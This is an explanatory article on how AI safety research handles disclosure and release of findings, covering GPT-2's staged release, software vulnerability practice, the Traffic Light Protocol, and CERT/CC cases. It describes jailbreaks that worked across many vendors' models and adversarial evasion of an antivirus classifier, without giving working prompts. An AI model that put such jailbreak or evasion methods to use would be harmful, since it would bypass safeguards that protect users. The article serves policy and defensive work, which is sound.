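# Shared Disclosure Procedures and Release Tiers for AI Research

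## What institutions disclose, to whom, and why common rules are sought

A disclosure procedure, or playbook, is a written sequence of steps that specifies whom researchers tell about a finding, in what order, by what deadline and through which channel. A release tier is a category that specifies who may obtain the materials behind the finding and on what conditions. Research on the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI) needs both, because work that exposes a weakness often also produces the means to exploit it. Universities, companies, conferences and governments have mostly written their rules separately, and a team that must follow several sets of rules may be unable to comply with them all.

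Much of this research looks for flaws. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or usage policy, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report such problems, makes nearly the same distinction. One common flaw is the jailbreak, a technique that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. Other projects build something open to misuse, such as a program that writes convincing propaganda, without finding a flaw in any product.

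### What a study produces

An artefact is anything a study produces besides its text. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, advises researchers to consider each component of their work separately. A team worried about its model can publish a smaller version, or let people use the model only through an online interface. It can also publish code that trains a system on one graphics chip but does not easily scale to hundreds. These choices matter because the same file can help a replicator, who reruns the study to check it; a defender, who has to fix or guard a system; and a misuser.

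| Artefact | Use to a replicator | Use to a defender | Use to a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reruns the experiment | Tests whether a fix holds | Automates the attack |
| Data for training or testing | Repeats the training or scoring on the same items | Supplies examples for training a filter | Supplies material for training a harmful system |
| Prompts (the inputs given to a model) | Allows a check of the reported success rate | Shows exactly what to block | Works as a ready-made attack |
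| Transcripts (records of inputs and replies) | Allows a second opinion on how the authors graded the replies | Shows how serious the failure is | May contain the dangerous instructions themselves |
| Evaluation results | Gives a figure to compare against | Helps rank which repair is most urgent | Points to the weakest system |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | Allows tests on the identical model | Allows study of its inner workings | Gives a permanent copy whose safeguards can be stripped out |

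To check a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", an outsider needs the prompts, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and the model's version, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Developers told Longpre and colleagues that when they receive a report, they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, because companies offer one model through many products.

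A waiting period suits jailbreak prompts much better than transcripts. After a developer blocks a jailbreak, the prompts become much less effective against that model, though they may still work on another. A transcript with usable instructions for a weapon is just as dangerous after the fix. Weights are a harder case still, because publication is irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that an operator who serves a model to identified users can monitor them, cut them off or patch the model, whereas people who download the weights can alter them and upload the altered copies.

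Even if researchers withhold every artefact, the text of a paper can still carry some of the danger. The usual term for this is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes hazards from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from hazards that lie in a general idea. It also describes the attention hazard, in which pointing out a potent possibility can help an adversary even when every detail is already public. For example, a paper reporting that some combination of well-known tricks defeats a model may spare an attacker a long search. But a clumsy attempt to suppress information can also draw attention to its value.

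### Telling people and handing over materials

Most arrangements in use fall into three tiers. Open artefacts are available to anyone without approval. Gated artefacts are available under stated conditions to people or organisations that a gatekeeper has approved. Confidential artefacts are available only to named parties who need them to fix or assess a problem.

Release tiers determine who may have the materials, while the disclosure procedure determines who is told about the flaw. People often confuse the two when they ask whether a team should "publish". A team can publicly announce that a jailbreak exists while keeping the prompts confidential. It can also give its code to approved replicators who have no part in the repair. A developer may hear of a problem promptly and still be unable to fix it because nobody sent the prompts.

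What institutions disclose, and to whom, can change over time. An embargo is an agreed period during which the parties do not make a finding public. It is part of coordinated disclosure, the software security practice of first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or an agreed period. When an embargo ends, the finding can be announced, but whether the transcripts can also be released is a separate decision. A procedure that leaves this unstated makes a later dispute more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, propose separating the two in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Confidentiality agreements would continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period.

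### GPT-2 and the first publication norms

The AI field's first prominent experiment with release tiers began in February 2019, when OpenAI publicly announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI initially released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It withheld the larger versions over concerns about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The company then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

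In the meantime OpenAI ran what amounted to a gated tier, in which four research institutions studied the unreleased model. It also published a model-sharing agreement that other organisations could reuse. One partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that users could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. With the last release OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but acknowledged that it would help people trying to evade detection.

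By the end the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This is weak support for staging, because one would expect the same result if the model had never been very dangerous. More than five groups had also built their own versions by August, so the delay held back only one copy of a capability that others could reproduce. Staging can also fail because the weights leak early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of its weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service began.

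OpenAI also did not know whom to contact at other laboratories, or what process to follow, when it wanted to discuss unreleased models. The Partnership on AI took up the wider question in a project on publication norms, which produced six recommendations in May 2021. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) asked researchers to report more about their work and discuss its possible consequences openly. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier and commend people who identified harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider discussion of consequences in peer review and to set up a separate review process for risky papers.

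These norms were for each group to adopt on its own. The Partnership on AI did not propose a universal editorial policy because publishing venues differ so much, and it listed the conflict between academic and industrial norms as unresolved. Companies had been criticized for publishing papers without data or code, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was withholding them out of real concern about misuse or to protect a trade secret.

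### Three senses of interoperability

Rules are interoperable when people can use them across institutions without redoing the work. Governments faced the same problem when connecting their digital services, and the European Commission's *Interoperability layers* divides it into legal, organisational, semantic and technical layers. The EOSC Secretariat's *EOSC Interoperability Framework*, written for a European project on shared research infrastructure, applies the same layers to research artefacts such as software code and laboratory protocols. Three senses of interoperability are enough for disclosure.

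When institutions' disclosure procedures have matching steps, a report made under one procedure counts as a valid step under another. If one developer starts the embargo when it receives a report and another starts it when it confirms the flaw, the same report will have two different publication dates.

When institutions use the same vocabulary and formats, the recipient of a report can understand what the sender meant and process the report without retyping it. Without shared terms, one company may class a jailbreak as a security vulnerability while another treats it as a complaint about content, so the same report goes to different staff with different powers. The term "gated" is also ambiguous, since it could mean clicking to accept a licence or undergoing a month of background checks.

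Legal permissions are compatible when the contracts, licences and laws on each side allow the transfer. A shared format does not help a team that has signed an agreement forbidding it to send the report, so legal restrictions can stall progress on the other two senses.

### A jailbreak that works on three models

In a hypothetical case, a university team, one of whose authors works for a company, finds a jailbreak that works on models from three developers, A, B and C. The team has a paper, attack code, prompts and transcripts. It wants all three developers to fix the flaw and hopes to present the work at a conference. The developers' terms below resemble real ones that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026. The other rows are invented but describe familiar kinds of terms.

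| Party | Rule on telling others | Rule on the materials |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | No disclosure outside its programme without its consent | Prompts, outputs and findings all fall under a confidentiality agreement |
| Developer B | Publication after the two sides agree a date; the team may warn other affected developers | No confidentiality agreement |
| Developer C | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | No secure channel for sending them |
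| University and funder | Prompt publication of results | Open data and code |
| The company author's employer | Internal review before submission | The employer may claim the code |
| Conference | Fixed submission deadline | Reviewers need enough material to check the result |

The order of the reports may decide the outcome. If the team signs A's agreement first, it may lose the right to warn B and C, even though B would have welcomed the warning and imposed no such condition. If it goes to B first, the two can agree on a publication date, but that date doesn't account for C, which has not acknowledged the flaw and may not have begun a repair. Publishing the prompts on that date would give anyone who uses C's model a working attack.

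The conference creates another conflict, because sending the prompts to reviewers is itself a disclosure, which A's agreement may forbid, while withholding them may get the paper rejected. The Partnership on AI anticipated a similar case, in which a team thinks it would be irresponsible to publish its data and a conference rejects its paper because all data must be public. It also anticipated a case in which a grant depends on open publication and the risk is discovered halfway through the project. The team could satisfy the university by releasing everything or Developer A by releasing nothing, but neither would get the flaw fixed at C.

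### The arguments for and against common rules

The simplest argument for common rules is that they would save researchers work. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often had to fill in many forms with largely overlapping questions to reach everyone a flaw affected. A common form would not solve every reporting problem, however. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Researchers could not use a common form to report flaws to those companies until the companies named someone to receive it.

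Developers should repair flaws faster if everyone affected receives a complete report on the same day, though this is a reasonable expectation more than a finding. A developer can still ignore a perfect report, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future research how their shared reporting system would affect reporting rates and the speed of sorting reports.

The argument that common rules would make claims checkable applies more to artefacts than to warnings. Companies cite safety tests when they decide to release a model, but Vishwarupe and colleagues judge that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Their example is a claim that outside testers found no increase in weapons risk above a threshold, for which the developer almost never publishes the test protocol or the reason for choosing that threshold. An agreed tier of restricted access would let qualified outsiders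 examine such evidence without making it public. The case for this tier is strong where the only current options are full release and a claim without evidence.

One objection to common rules is that they would treat different risks alike. An embargo is useful only if someone can use the time. A software bug usually has an owner who can repair it. The jailbreak in the example has three owners, who disagree about whether it is their problem. A method for making realistic fake video has no owner who can repair the weakness because, as the Partnership on AI observed, it exploits a weakness in human eyesight. A ninety-day wait that protects users in one case may be pointless in another and far too short in a third. Sorting research by level of risk, as biologists do with laboratory work, would partly answer this objection, but people would still disagree about which level a given paper belongs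 in.

The other objection is about power. Whoever defines a reportable flaw also decides which complaints a developer may disregard, and Longpre and colleagues concede that such definitions rest on contestable choices about acceptable behaviour. They also expect a machine-readable system to be easier for large organisations to adopt than for small ones. Developers who control early access also have power over auditors, who may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. To address this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access. The board would take that choice away from the developer, but it would have to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, which costs money and invites the charge that the board is itself a gatekeeper.

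## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed

Software developers have used shared disclosure procedures for decades, and many proposals for AI borrow from them. A software vulnerability is a security flaw in a program, such as one that lets someone read another user's files. A program's vendor is the company or volunteer project that maintains it. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has been a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps them agree on a publication date. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that anyone with a finding should keep asking: what to do with the information and who else to tell.

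### Three bugs, from report to publication

On 27 February 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, reported three vulnerabilities to Imagination, a British company whose PowerVR graphics designs other firms build into their chips. The team's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists the dates. Project Zero sends each vendor a detailed technical description with a deadline. The description is confidential until publication, and until then only team members can read the matching entry in Project Zero's bug tracker.

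Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero makes a bug's existence public within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. It publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but withholds anything that would help someone find the bug.

The vendor's staff then triage the report: they reproduce the bug, decide whether it is a security problem and rank it against their other work. If they decline to fix it, Project Zero publishes the details as an ordinary bug, along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Project Zero says this rule has led to more careful triage (Google Project Zero, 2019).

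Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to make a patch available and sets publication of the technical details 30 days after the patch. Imagination fixed two of the bugs on 22 May, 84 days after the report, so their details were due on 21 June. It fixed the third on 8 June, after 101 days, which missed the 28 May deadline but fell within a 14-day grace period that vendors can request. With the grace period, the third bug's details were due on 27 June, the 120th day, rather than on 28 May, eleven days before the patch was available.

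Around the time of the patch, the vendor usually obtains an identifier for the bug and publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the remedy. Users may still be exposed. Phone makers have to build Imagination's fix into their own updates, and for all three bugs the log lists the date when the first user's device was protected as "unknown". Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", and the early announcements are meant to alert companies that must add a fix to their own products. By 3 November 2026 the log listed 57 bugs that Project Zero had reported that year and vendors had fixed, but it had a date for the first protected device for only 11 of them.

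### What the shared parts standardise

Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147, revised in 2018, covers how a vendor communicates with outsiders, including receiving reports, keeping finders informed and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, revised in 2019, covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to developing and releasing a remedy. Finders can expect the same stages in the same order from any vendor that follows both standards. The standards are voluntary and don't set a single deadline for repairs, although some laws now require vendors to report certain vulnerabilities.

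A coordinator is most useful when a finder cannot reach the vendor or when several vendors share a flaw. CERT/CC, one such coordinator, forwards the report to each affected vendor and publishes a numbered note, by default 45 days after the first report. A joint guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries urges vendors to set up disclosure programmes that researchers can use without fear of undue legal action.

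The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs. CISA is the programme's only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An identifier such as CVE-2017-9788 lets a finder, a vendor and a customer confirm they are discussing the same bug. MITRE delegates the numbering to other organisations, including many vendors. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, counted about 120 of these numbering authorities and 140,000 CVE entries by August 2020, up from 1,500 in 1999.

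The programme works without a strict definition of a vulnerability. If the product's owner considers an issue a vulnerability, it counts as one, even if others disagree. If a numbering authority determines that an issue violates the product's security policy, the issue should count, and if a reported issue merely has a negative impact, it may count. This flexibility lets industries and legal systems with different definitions use one numbering scheme. It also suggests that AI developers could share identifiers for flaws before agreeing on a definition.

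Much routine security work now depends on these numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries with a CVE identifier, so federal rules that tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities in practice cover only those with a number. Commercial scanners also match installed software against the list. Even a serious flaw can therefore go unnoticed if it has no number.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions. Four concern the difficulty of an attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user must do something. One is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the other three concern the loss of confidentiality,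 integrity and availability. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the question about spread with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. The base score describes a reasonable worst case, and an organisation still has to consider whether it uses the product.

Advisories also have a common format. Guidance summarised by CPO Magazine recommends the Common Security Advisory Framework, which lets a customer's software read an advisory without anyone retyping it.

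### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers set no deadlines and let vendors choose the publication date, reasoning that earlier disclosure would expose users to attack. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The case for a deadline depends on how often attackers already know about a bug that the vendor believes is secret. Google Project Zero cannot measure this directly but has seen it happen often enough to plan for it. It may be growing more common because, as Lang (2026) of Red Hat observed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, separate groups using AI now report the same bug during an embargo.

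One objection to publishing an unfixed bug is that it helps attackers. Google Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one of the bugs an attack needs, and that anyone able to build the rest of the attack could have found another way in. This argument is reasonable for a memory error deep inside a phone, but less reassuring for design flaws and other bugs that take little extra work to exploit. The team acknowledges that these are the bugs opportunistic attackers wait for.

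By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 bugs reported by Project Zero before publication. Of the 1,927 reported since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the next two weeks. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. These figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but without a comparison group they are weak evidence of how much the deadline contributed. Vendors also improved their update systems over the same period. Some moved Project Zero's reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from making other finders wait longer.

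Better evidence on cause comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports, to model how long vendors took to release a patch. Public disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at a given moment. For illustration, a vendor with a steady 1% chance of patching each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40.

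They also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors responded faster to severe vulnerabilities and more slowly to those that CERT/CC had not disclosed. The main result held in a second public data set. Early disclosure was not random, so the disclosed vulnerabilities may have differed in ways the model didn't account for. The study also measured the effect of actual publication, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. Overall, the evidence supports having a deadline but doesn't show that 90 days is better than 45 or 120.

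Project Zero shortens its deadline to seven days if attackers are already using a bug, with a possible three-day extension. Google has made exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. A deadline cannot force a vendor to fix a bug. On 3 November 2026, the log listed six bugs still unfixed after their deadlines, five of them in Android or Pixel, both Google products.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

During an embargo, the people who know about a bug need a quick way to tell one another how widely they may share the information. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains, provides labels for this. Version 2.0, published in 2022, renamed the white label and added a stricter version of the amber label.

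| Label | With whom the recipient may share the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody; it is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation, and among its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not through public channels |
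| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between the two amber labels could matter a great deal for AI. If a finder sends a developer a set of jailbreak prompts under TLP:AMBER, the developer may pass them to a business customer that needs them to protect its own service. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the developer may not share them with that customer. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the source.

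TLP controls only onward sharing. A label doesn't specify when an embargo ends, how recipients must store or encrypt a file, or whether they may run the code inside it. It is not a licence or a contract, so a recipient who ignores it mainly risks being left out of future disclosures. The labels also don't match release tiers exactly. Red and the two ambers suit confidential artefacts. Green resembles a gated tier, except that nobody checks who belongs to the "community", and a file can be passed on many times without anyone recording who has it.

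### Spectre and Meltdown

The hardest test of these arrangements began on 1 June 2017, when Project Zero reported a new kind of flaw to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a hostile program can use them to work out secrets. Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel chips, let a program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre tricked other programs into leaking their own memory and affected nearly every major processor design.

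No single vendor could fix the flaws, because chip designers had to change the code built into their processors, operating system developers had to change how their systems separated memory, and browsers and cloud services needed their own updates. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and elsewhere also found the flaws independently during 2017. The companies chose 9 January 2018 for a joint announcement, far beyond the usual 90-day deadline, which Google agreed to extend.

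Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and selected Linux developers were among those who learned of the flaws in advance, but many smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, did not. The developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system, heard only in late December. Intel later told the US Congress that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team before the flaws became public, and the Wall Street Journal reported that some of Intel's Chinese customers had known earlier. CERT/CC also had no advance notice. Its first note recommended replacing the processor, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates.

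The embargo ended early because part of the fix was developed in public. Linux developers discuss and publish most of their changes openly, and in late 2017 outsiders noticed that a large change to memory handling was moving unusually fast. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips didn't need the change, which hinted at the cause. *The Register*, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January. Outsiders had a working attack by the next day, and the companies announced the flaws six days earlier than planned. The embargo had lasted 216 days by Google Project Zero's count.

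Telling more organizations in advance would have left fewer defenders unprepared, but the information might have leaked sooner. Google Project Zero ordinarily refuses to share reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. In its guidelines on multi-party disclosure, first issued in 2017 and revised in 2020, FIRST instead advised vendors to build relationships with suppliers and customers before a crisis, bring in a coordinator where one would help, and plan for an early leak. In 2019 the Linux kernel developers set up a procedure for embargoed hardware flaws, with an encrypted mailing list and a memorandum of understanding in place of confidentiality agreements. ISO and IEC published a technical report on multi-party disclosure, ISO/IEC TR 5895, in 2022. None of this guidance gives the finder of a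 vulnerability a formula for deciding whom to tell in advance.

### Machine-readable procedures

When a dozen organisations handle one flaw, they can easily lose track of who has confirmed it and whether the embargo still holds. Vultron, a protocol from CERT/CC, represents both as states that computers could exchange. The Software Engineering Institute, the Carnegie Mellon centre that houses CERT/CC, published a report on Vultron in 2022.

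Vultron tracks the report, the embargo and the case separately. Each participant has its own state for the report (received, valid, invalid, accepted, deferred or closed), so one vendor can accept a report that another has judged invalid. The embargo can be absent, proposed, active, under revision or over.

A case's state consists of six facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows, whether attack code is public and whether attacks have occurred. The first three can only become true in that order, which leaves four combinations. Each of the last three may be true or false, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. Once the public knows, or attack code or attacks appear, participants should end the embargo. Under this rule, everyone in the Spectre embargo would have known what to do on 3 January, but CERT/CC would still have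 been left out of the embargo.

The steps of a procedure can also be machine-readable. Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) is an open format for security playbooks, most of which describe how to respond to an attack. *Cybersecurity Playbook Sharing with STIX 2.1* (Mavroeidis and Zych, 2022) describes a CACAO file as containing a workflow with its conditions, the commands for each step and the targets that carry them out. Data markings specify how recipients may handle and share the file, and a digital signature can prove who wrote it. Mavroeidis and Zych designed a way to send these files through STIX, a common language for exchanging threat information. They wrapped each playbook in a description that lists its creator, its creation date and whether the creator has withdrawn it.

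Security playbooks can include steps that people carry out by hand, so a disclosure procedure could in principle be written as a playbook. Each step could pair a condition with a command, such as "If the vendor has not replied within seven days, contact the coordinator." A university could then adopt another's procedure by changing the contact addresses. But the most contentious steps are judgements, such as whether a flaw is serious enough to justify breaking an embargo, and a common format would only record that someone has to make them.

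### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked how much of software disclosure practice would transfer to AI. It raised the possibility that people should assume AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private warnings unnecessary. It also asked what the equivalent of patching would be for an AI system.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that the AI field took both concepts and conclusions about openness from software security. In their analysis, publication gives knowledge to attackers and defenders alike, so the question is which side gains more. Attackers gain little from a paper if they already had the knowledge, would soon have found it, or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain only if they can turn the knowledge into protection, which requires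 that a solution exists, that people work on it, and that it reaches everyone at risk at a tolerable cost.

Disclosing software bugs often favours defence by these tests, because attackers often find the bugs independently, vendors can usually write a patch, and the patch can reach millions of machines over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe argued against assuming the same of AI research, particularly where the weakness lies in people or institutions, as with realistic fake video. They urged the AI field to draw on a broader range of neighbouring fields and to write rules for its own problems.

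Their argument undermines a single 90-day rule for every kind of finding, but it doesn't establish that secrecy is better. A defence that takes years to build gives researchers a reason to warn people early, and secrecy achieves little if attackers would soon make the same discovery. The argument also applies to some flaws in AI systems more than others. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists ordinary programming errors in AI software, such as one from September 2026 that lets an attacker crash ExLlamaV3, a program for running language models. The usual procedure suits such bugs, which have a vendor and a patch, but it is harder to apply to flaws in the model itself.

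### CERT/CC's cases

CERT/CC learned its first lesson from a flaw that no one was clearly responsible for fixing. Developers train most modern AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Models trained this way to sort inputs into categories are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to force a wrong answer, such as a stop sign with a sticker that makes a driving system misread it. CERT/CC published a note on the problem (VU#425163) and then had to work out whom to notify. The researchers who devised the algorithm didn't run the systems that used it, and another paper from them would not have fixed anything. The companies that ran those systems were impossible to list, because companies rarely disclose how their products were trained.

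Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, used the same note to test the shared parts one by one. The flaw qualified for a number under a literal reading of the CVE rules, but CERT/CC did not assign one. A single number would have covered every affected product, since nobody knew a secure way to use the algorithm. Several staff thought the flaw was better described as a category of weakness than as a vulnerability in a product, partly because no vendor owned the algorithm.

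Severity scoring implausibly gave an image sorter on someone's phone the same maximum score as a self-driving car. An attacker could force the error over a network, without privileges or help from a user, and in the worst case could crash a car. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, these conditions give 3.9 points for ease of attack and 5.8 for impact. The formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the damage spreads beyond the component, then caps the resulting 10.4 at 10. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault, since a "reasonable worst case" means little for an algorithm with unlimited uses.

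They also found that researchers who studied attacks on machine learning usually published without warning anyone, while security staff expected private notice first. Many of these researchers would have been puzzled to see an identifier assigned to a problem their field had discussed for years. An identifier might at least have started a conversation between the two groups, but it would have alerted companies to a problem without giving them a fix to install.

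A flaw can have a clear owner and still not receive a CVE number. In 2019, researchers made malicious files look harmless to Cylance, an antivirus product that relied on machine learning, by adding harmless text to them. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), the case received a CERT/CC note but no CVE number. The paper proposes a separate process for flaws in AI. However, the CVE list does include some attacks on models. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analyses entries from 2021 to 2025, using one category for such attacks and another for weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

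In 2025 CERT/CC coordinated a case much like the hypothetical jailbreak that works on three models. Two finders had reported jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on AI services from many companies, and one of the jailbreaks worked on services from eight. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first group had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

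CERT/CC reported that various vendors had altered their services, but of the seven companies on its contact list, only DeepSeek had a statement in the public entry. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The entry listed DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although its description named DeepSeek among the affected services. A coordinator can therefore get one warning to many AI companies within weeks, but CERT/CC could not get them to agree that the report described a vulnerability or to explain publicly what they had changed.

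*Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that published attacks on machine learning often ignore practical obstacles such as poor lighting, noisy data or the difficulty of reaching the system. It recommends that disclosures include working exploits more often, so that readers can judge the danger. For jailbreaks, this conflicts with the case for keeping prompts confidential. A gated tier would partly address both concerns.

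### What counts as a fix

Security teams distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes an attack harder but leaves the weakness in place. Most repairs to a language model are closer to mitigations. A developer can filter inputs and outputs, suspend accounts, or train the model further to refuse a request. None of these removes an identifiable line of code that caused the failure, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* treats the meaning of "fixing" an AI vulnerability as an open question.

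This makes deadlines harder to apply. Project Zero's 30-day period starts when a patch reaches users, and testers can check whether the old attack still works. If a developer blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak, the model would pass that test even though a paraphrase still works. A workable rule would have to define the repair statistically. For example, the parties might agree that the attack must succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts across a set of reworded prompts that the developer has not seen. Spring and colleagues considered a similar approach for classifiers, in which an acceptable error rate serves as the security policy, and warned that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about. Further training can also change other behaviour, so later versions of the model would need the same test.

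A developer can patch a hosted model for everyone at once, but the upstream gap returns when other companies build products on the model, especially if they depend on a particular version. CERT/CC compares such models to the sealed components inside many devices, which the companies using them often cannot inspect or easily replace.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can repair only the next release. Millions of people also run old versions of ordinary software, but they are the potential victims of an attack and so have a reason to update. A company that hosts a downloaded model and wants to stop strangers from manipulating it has a similar reason, and a private warning would give it time to add a filter. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install a fix, so that copy will stay vulnerable however long the embargo lasts. Researchers who find a jailbreak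 for such a model therefore have to decide whether to release the prompts at all.

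## Project Glasswing: confidentiality rules for flaws found by AI

AI models can also overload the disclosure procedure for ordinary software bugs, because they find bugs much faster than people can check and fix them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

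Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, it combined several bugs to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

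### The model and the bugs it finds

Glasswing restricted both the model and the vulnerabilities that partners found with it. The model was a gated artefact that approved organisations used through Anthropic's service or a cloud company's, so they did not need the weights and Anthropic could end their access. This restriction had no end date. Before releasing models of this class widely, Anthropic wanted safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs. In June, it acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them.

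Vulnerabilities need secrecy for a shorter time than the model that finds them. Attackers can use the details until the vendor issues a patch and users install it. After that, secrecy mainly hurts defenders who need to know what to update. Some people who need to know about a bug also don't need the model. For example, a hospital that runs a vulnerable program has to know about the bug, but it has no use for a tool that could find thousands more.

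### The confidentiality agreements and their revision

Under the original agreements, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Tech Brew reported that the partners had asked for this confidentiality. A company scanning its own products would understandably not want a list of its unpatched bugs to circulate. But the rule also covered bugs in shared code, so if a bank in the programme found a flaw in a library that a hospital outside the programme also used, the bank could discuss the flaw with other partners but could not warn the hospital.

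Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that non-disclosure agreements had prevented participants from sharing information about critical vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been making a similar case in private because the programme left out most bank supervisors.

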